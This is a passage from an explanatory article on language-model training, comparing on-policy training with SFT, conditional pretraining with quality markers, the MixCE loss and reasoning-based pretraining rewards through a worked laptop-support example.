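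Suppose the base model would also answer the laptop message with a support centre's official script once in 1,000 replies, and that the script helps. Three policies that always help are then at very different distances from the base model.

| Policy | KL from the base model |
|---|---|
| Checklist and clarifying question in the base model's proportions | 1.90 |
| Checklist only | 2.30 |
| Official script only | 6.91 |

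On-policy training reinforces replies that the model already gives, so it will probably end near one of the first two policies. SFT on the official script leads to the third, because it trains the model to imitate the examples even if they are far from its current replies. All three policies do equally well on the new task, but the third requires a much larger change to the network, which is more likely to affect other tasks.

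The same table shows why a model can remember old skills and still lose variety. A model that only ever gives the checklist has no variety left, yet it is just 0.41 further from the base model than the closest possible solution. Dropping replies adds little to the KL in this direction, as long as the remaining one was fairly common. Studies of forgetting mostly test whether a model can still do other tasks, while studies of variety measure how many different replies it gives to the same prompt.

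Lost variety is harder to tell apart from forgetting on problems that a model solves only occasionally. Li and colleagues' reward-trained models, for example, could no longer solve some database questions within 16 attempts, which could count as either. So "preserving earlier abilities" is accurate mainly for what a model can do on its first attempt.

On-policy training also does not completely prevent forgetting. Reward training made InstructGPT worse at several standard tests. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on one domain after another, its accuracy in mathematics declined during the software stage, although both stages used reinforcement learning. Training on the student's own replies preserves only the behaviour that appears in them, and a model writes few mathematical proofs while working on software.

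Comparisons of reinforcement learning with SFT also change the training text and the divergence together, so they don't show which one protects old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) later used self-distillation on the model's own replies to teach it new tasks without losing old ones. The paper describes the loss as reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman found that the code uses forward KL. If the reported results came from that code, a model can keep its earlier abilities without a mode-seeking loss. A developer could then train on the student's own text for retention and choose the divergence to preserve variety.

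## Putting reward signals into pretraining

Fine-tuning, reward training and distillation all start from a model that has already learned to imitate its data, including the bad text. Developers can instead change pretraining, by labeling the text according to quality, adding a term to the loss, or rewarding the model for reasoning that helps it predict the text.

### Learning the label along with the text

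In conditional training, a reward function scores each piece of training text, and a program puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns from all of this text by ordinary maximum likelihood. To generate text, the developer gives the model the "good" marker, and the model continues from there.

Suppose the scorer marks the checklist and the clarifying question as good and the other three replies to the laptop message as bad.

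| Reply | No marker | After "good" | After "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checklist of steps | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A clarifying question | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Wrong advice | 0.15 | 0 | 0.18 |
| A sarcastic remark | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 |
| "Same problem here" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.47 |

Good replies make up 15 per cent of the data. Weighting the last two columns by 0.15 and 0.85 and adding them gives the first column, so the model still covers everything people wrote. The objective is still forward KL from the training text, but the marker selects which part of the distribution the model samples from. A prompt does this too, but it relies on wording that happens to accompany good text.

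If good replies earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, penalised reward training approaches the filtered model as $\beta$ falls, and this is the same model as the "good" column. Conditional training targets it without sampling from the model being trained, so it avoids the process by which reward training favours replies that are already common.

It also limits the effect of some scoring errors. The marker can make a reply at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as common as it is in the data. Gibberish with a probability of one in a billion therefore stays below seven in a billion, whatever its score. Errors in scoring common replies do more harm. If the scorer marked all the wrong advice as good, half the replies after the "good" marker would be wrong advice.

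### Five objectives against plain likelihood

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared plain maximum likelihood with five ways of using reward scores in pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. Automatic classifiers and rule-based checkers scored each sentence or line.

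| Objective | What it does with the scores |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score |
| Conditional training | Keeps all the text and marks each segment good or bad |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of tokens in low-scoring segments |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiplies each segment's log-probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same after subtracting a learned estimate of the expected score |

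No other objective beat conditional training on both quality and general ability in any of the three tasks. In the offensive text task, conditional training reduced the average probability of toxicity to 0.0011, from 0.0141 under plain likelihood. Filtering came first or second at avoiding unwanted text, but it reduced general ability the most on two of the tasks. For the laptop message, a model trained on filtered text would give the same replies as one prompted with the "good" marker, but it would have learned from far less text.

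The exact optimum of reward-weighted regression is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}\, e^{R/\beta}$, which is the target of penalised reward training with the data distribution in place of the reference model. But the method reduced unwanted text only slightly and significantly harmed general ability. A likely reason is that mild weights leave most of the bad text in the target, while strong weights leave the model little to learn from.

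Conditional training had costs as well. Its samples used a somewhat less varied vocabulary, and it solved fewer programming problems than plain likelihood.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether feedback could be introduced later in training. They trained models with plain likelihood on 50 or 90 per cent of the tokens, then used the rest for supervised fine-tuning with the same scores. For personal information, labelling from the start gave 0.0013 detected items per character, compared with 0.0018 for fine-tuning on the last half and 0.0023 for fine-tuning on the last tenth. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out personal information, the model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds of attack to do as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one. Further rounds made every model worse.

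This is evidence against late supervised fine-tuning, but not against RLHF. The researchers tried reward training with a KL penalty but left it out because their runs did not match supervised fine-tuning. The tasks also involved faults a program can detect, and a style checker is much easier to build than a scorer for helpfulness.

At least one production model, Google's PaLM 2 (2023), has used this method. Korbak and colleagues cite it as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

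### Labels at larger scale

At NVIDIA, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied conditional training to much larger models in *Introspective X Training*. A judge model rates documents on qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and a program precedes each document with a label from low to high or a short written critique. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens and labeled only part of the data, mainly mathematics and code. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2.

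In a related experiment that continued training from an early checkpoint, the model used without a label did about as well as an ordinary one. This fits the laptop table, where averaging over both markers gives the ordinary distribution.

Labelling adds fairly little compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a 7.5-billion-parameter model needs 45 billion operations per token. Reading takes about two per parameter, so a judge that uses 3 billion parameters at a time adds about 6 billion, or 13 per cent, and later runs can reuse the labels. Cui and colleagues report reaching the same performance with up to 2.8 times less compute, including annotation. Gains on mathematics and code persisted when they started from checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 12 and 18 trillion tokens. The gains were smaller in SFT, at 0.8 to 1.7 points,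 where the examples are already selected. These labels describe documents, so the results concern knowledge and problem-solving more than how the model treats a user.

A remaining weakness is that the label competes with the rest of the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write ordinary next-token prediction as a mixture over possible labels $f$:

$$\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_f P(f \mid x_{<t})\; \pi_\theta(x_t \mid f, x_{<t})$$

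For the laptop message, the label's probability $P(f \mid x_{<t})$ is 0.15 for "good" and 0.85 for "bad", and a few sarcastic messages earlier in the conversation would lower the probability of "good". Supplying the label should remove this factor, but a network that reads labels and text in one stream may still follow the text instead of the label. Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, therefore reads its labels through a separate encoder that the text cannot alter. In its developers' tests, it resisted adversarial prompts that defeated comparable open models steered by prompts or internal activations.

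Developers also have to choose the labels before training, and they can't later select for a quality that nobody labelled. Castillo and colleagues reduce this problem with 844 labels, which they derived from features inside another language model.

### Adding a reverse term to the loss

It is possible to change the loss without any labels. Maximum likelihood penalises bad text only indirectly, so Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, add a term that averages over the model's own text:

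$$\min_\theta \; -\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] - (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big]$$

The second part, the reverse cross-entropy, is large when the model writes text that is improbable under the data. It equals the reverse KL plus the model's entropy, so minimising it alone would make the model always produce the most probable text.

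The term penalises text for being implausible, not for being unhelpful. With $\eta = 0.5$ and the true frequencies for the laptop message, the probability of "Same problem here" rises from 40 to 55 per cent at the optimum, and the share of helpful replies falls from 15 to 6.5 per cent.

Nobody knows $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for real text, so Zhang and colleagues approximate. They replace $\log p_{\text{data}}(x)$ with $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, which lets them turn an average over the model's samples into an average over the data:

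$$\nabla_\theta \sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\, p_{\text{data}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\pi_\theta(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The probability of a long text is vanishingly small, so they then weight each token separately. The gradient for a token in the data gets the weight

$$\eta + (1-\eta)\, \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, a token the model gives a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.55, and one it gives a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.11. The model therefore learns less from low-probability tokens, which helps if many of them are noise. The final method never samples the model's own text.

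MixCE adds negligible computation but usually makes prediction worse. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text gave a perplexity of 23.4 with MixCE and 18.2 with maximum likelihood. Plain samples from the MixCE model were closer to human writing, scoring 0.95 instead of 0.75 on Mauve, a measure of similarity to human text with a maximum of 1. Human judges preferred the MixCE samples for Wikipedia and web text, but not for stories. Carefully tuned nucleus sampling raised the maximum-likelihood model's Mauve score to 0.96, so much of the gain is available without changing the loss.

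The best $\eta$ also varied between datasets, and searching for it would take too much compute in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real text only by fine-tuning GPT-2.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps prediction

Reinforcement learning can also use ordinary text as its source of reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the start of a passage, writes out some reasoning, and guesses what comes next. It earns a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise.

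The researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model already trained in reasoning, and used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. On the hardest tokens in held-out problems, the trained model's accuracy was 23.8 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent for the starting model's ordinary predictions. The trained model was also more accurate on other mathematics questions, scoring 56.3 per cent against the starting model's 51.2 per cent.

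This reward favours the most common continuation. If each reply to the laptop message counts as one token, always guessing "Same problem here" gets an average reward of 0.40, while guessing in the data's proportions gets 0.285. Without the reasoning step, the expected reward is $\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\pi_\theta(x)$, the same quantity MixCE uses for its reverse term.

Maximum likelihood corresponds to a different reward. Suppose the model samples a token and receives a reward of $1/\pi_\theta$ when it matches the data. The reward is then larger for correct tokens to which the model gave low probability, and the average gradient is that of $\log \pi_\theta$. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) builds on this connection with a family of pretraining rewards that includes cross-entropy as a special case.

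Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, keep the logarithm. Their reward for a piece of reasoning $c$ is the improvement it brings to the prediction of the next token:

$$r(c) = \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. Averaged over the data, this is the cross-entropy without reasoning minus the cross-entropy with it. The entropy of the data cancels, which leaves

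$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(c)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \bar\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

with every distribution conditional on the text so far. The reward is highest when the prediction after reasoning equals the data distribution, so the method is reinforcement learning in the service of maximum likelihood.

Suppose a model without reasoning gives all five laptop replies a probability of 0.2. If it first recalls how people on forums usually respond, and its probabilities then match the exact frequencies, its average reward is 0.22. If it instead works out what the owner needs, and then gives 0.60 to the checklist and 0.30 to the clarifying question, its average reward is −1.44. Better reasoning may make a model a more capable assistant, but this reward does not train it to act as one.

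### What reasoning rewards cost and add

The method uses a lot of compute for each token it learns from. In their main setting, Hatamizadeh and colleagues sampled 16 pieces of reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens each, or as many as 32,768 tokens for one prediction. They therefore applied the reward to only one random token per document. Even so, processing 170 million tokens of text this way took as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion. At equal compute, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 43.4 per cent on mathematics and science tests with RLP and 38.0 per cent with ordinary training.

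They also applied RLP to an intermediate checkpoint of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The resulting model averaged 61.3 per cent, against 42.8 for a version that had continued ordinary pretraining. After both went through the same SFT and RLVR, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so later training could also supply much of the early advantage.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the idea from the next token to the next segment of text, but the text is still the standard for a correct prediction. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticises such rewards as a proxy and uses success on checkable tasks instead. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K was effective for a 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers adds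 a goal that prediction alone does not provide, but a program cannot check the answers to most requests to an assistant, including the one about the laptop.
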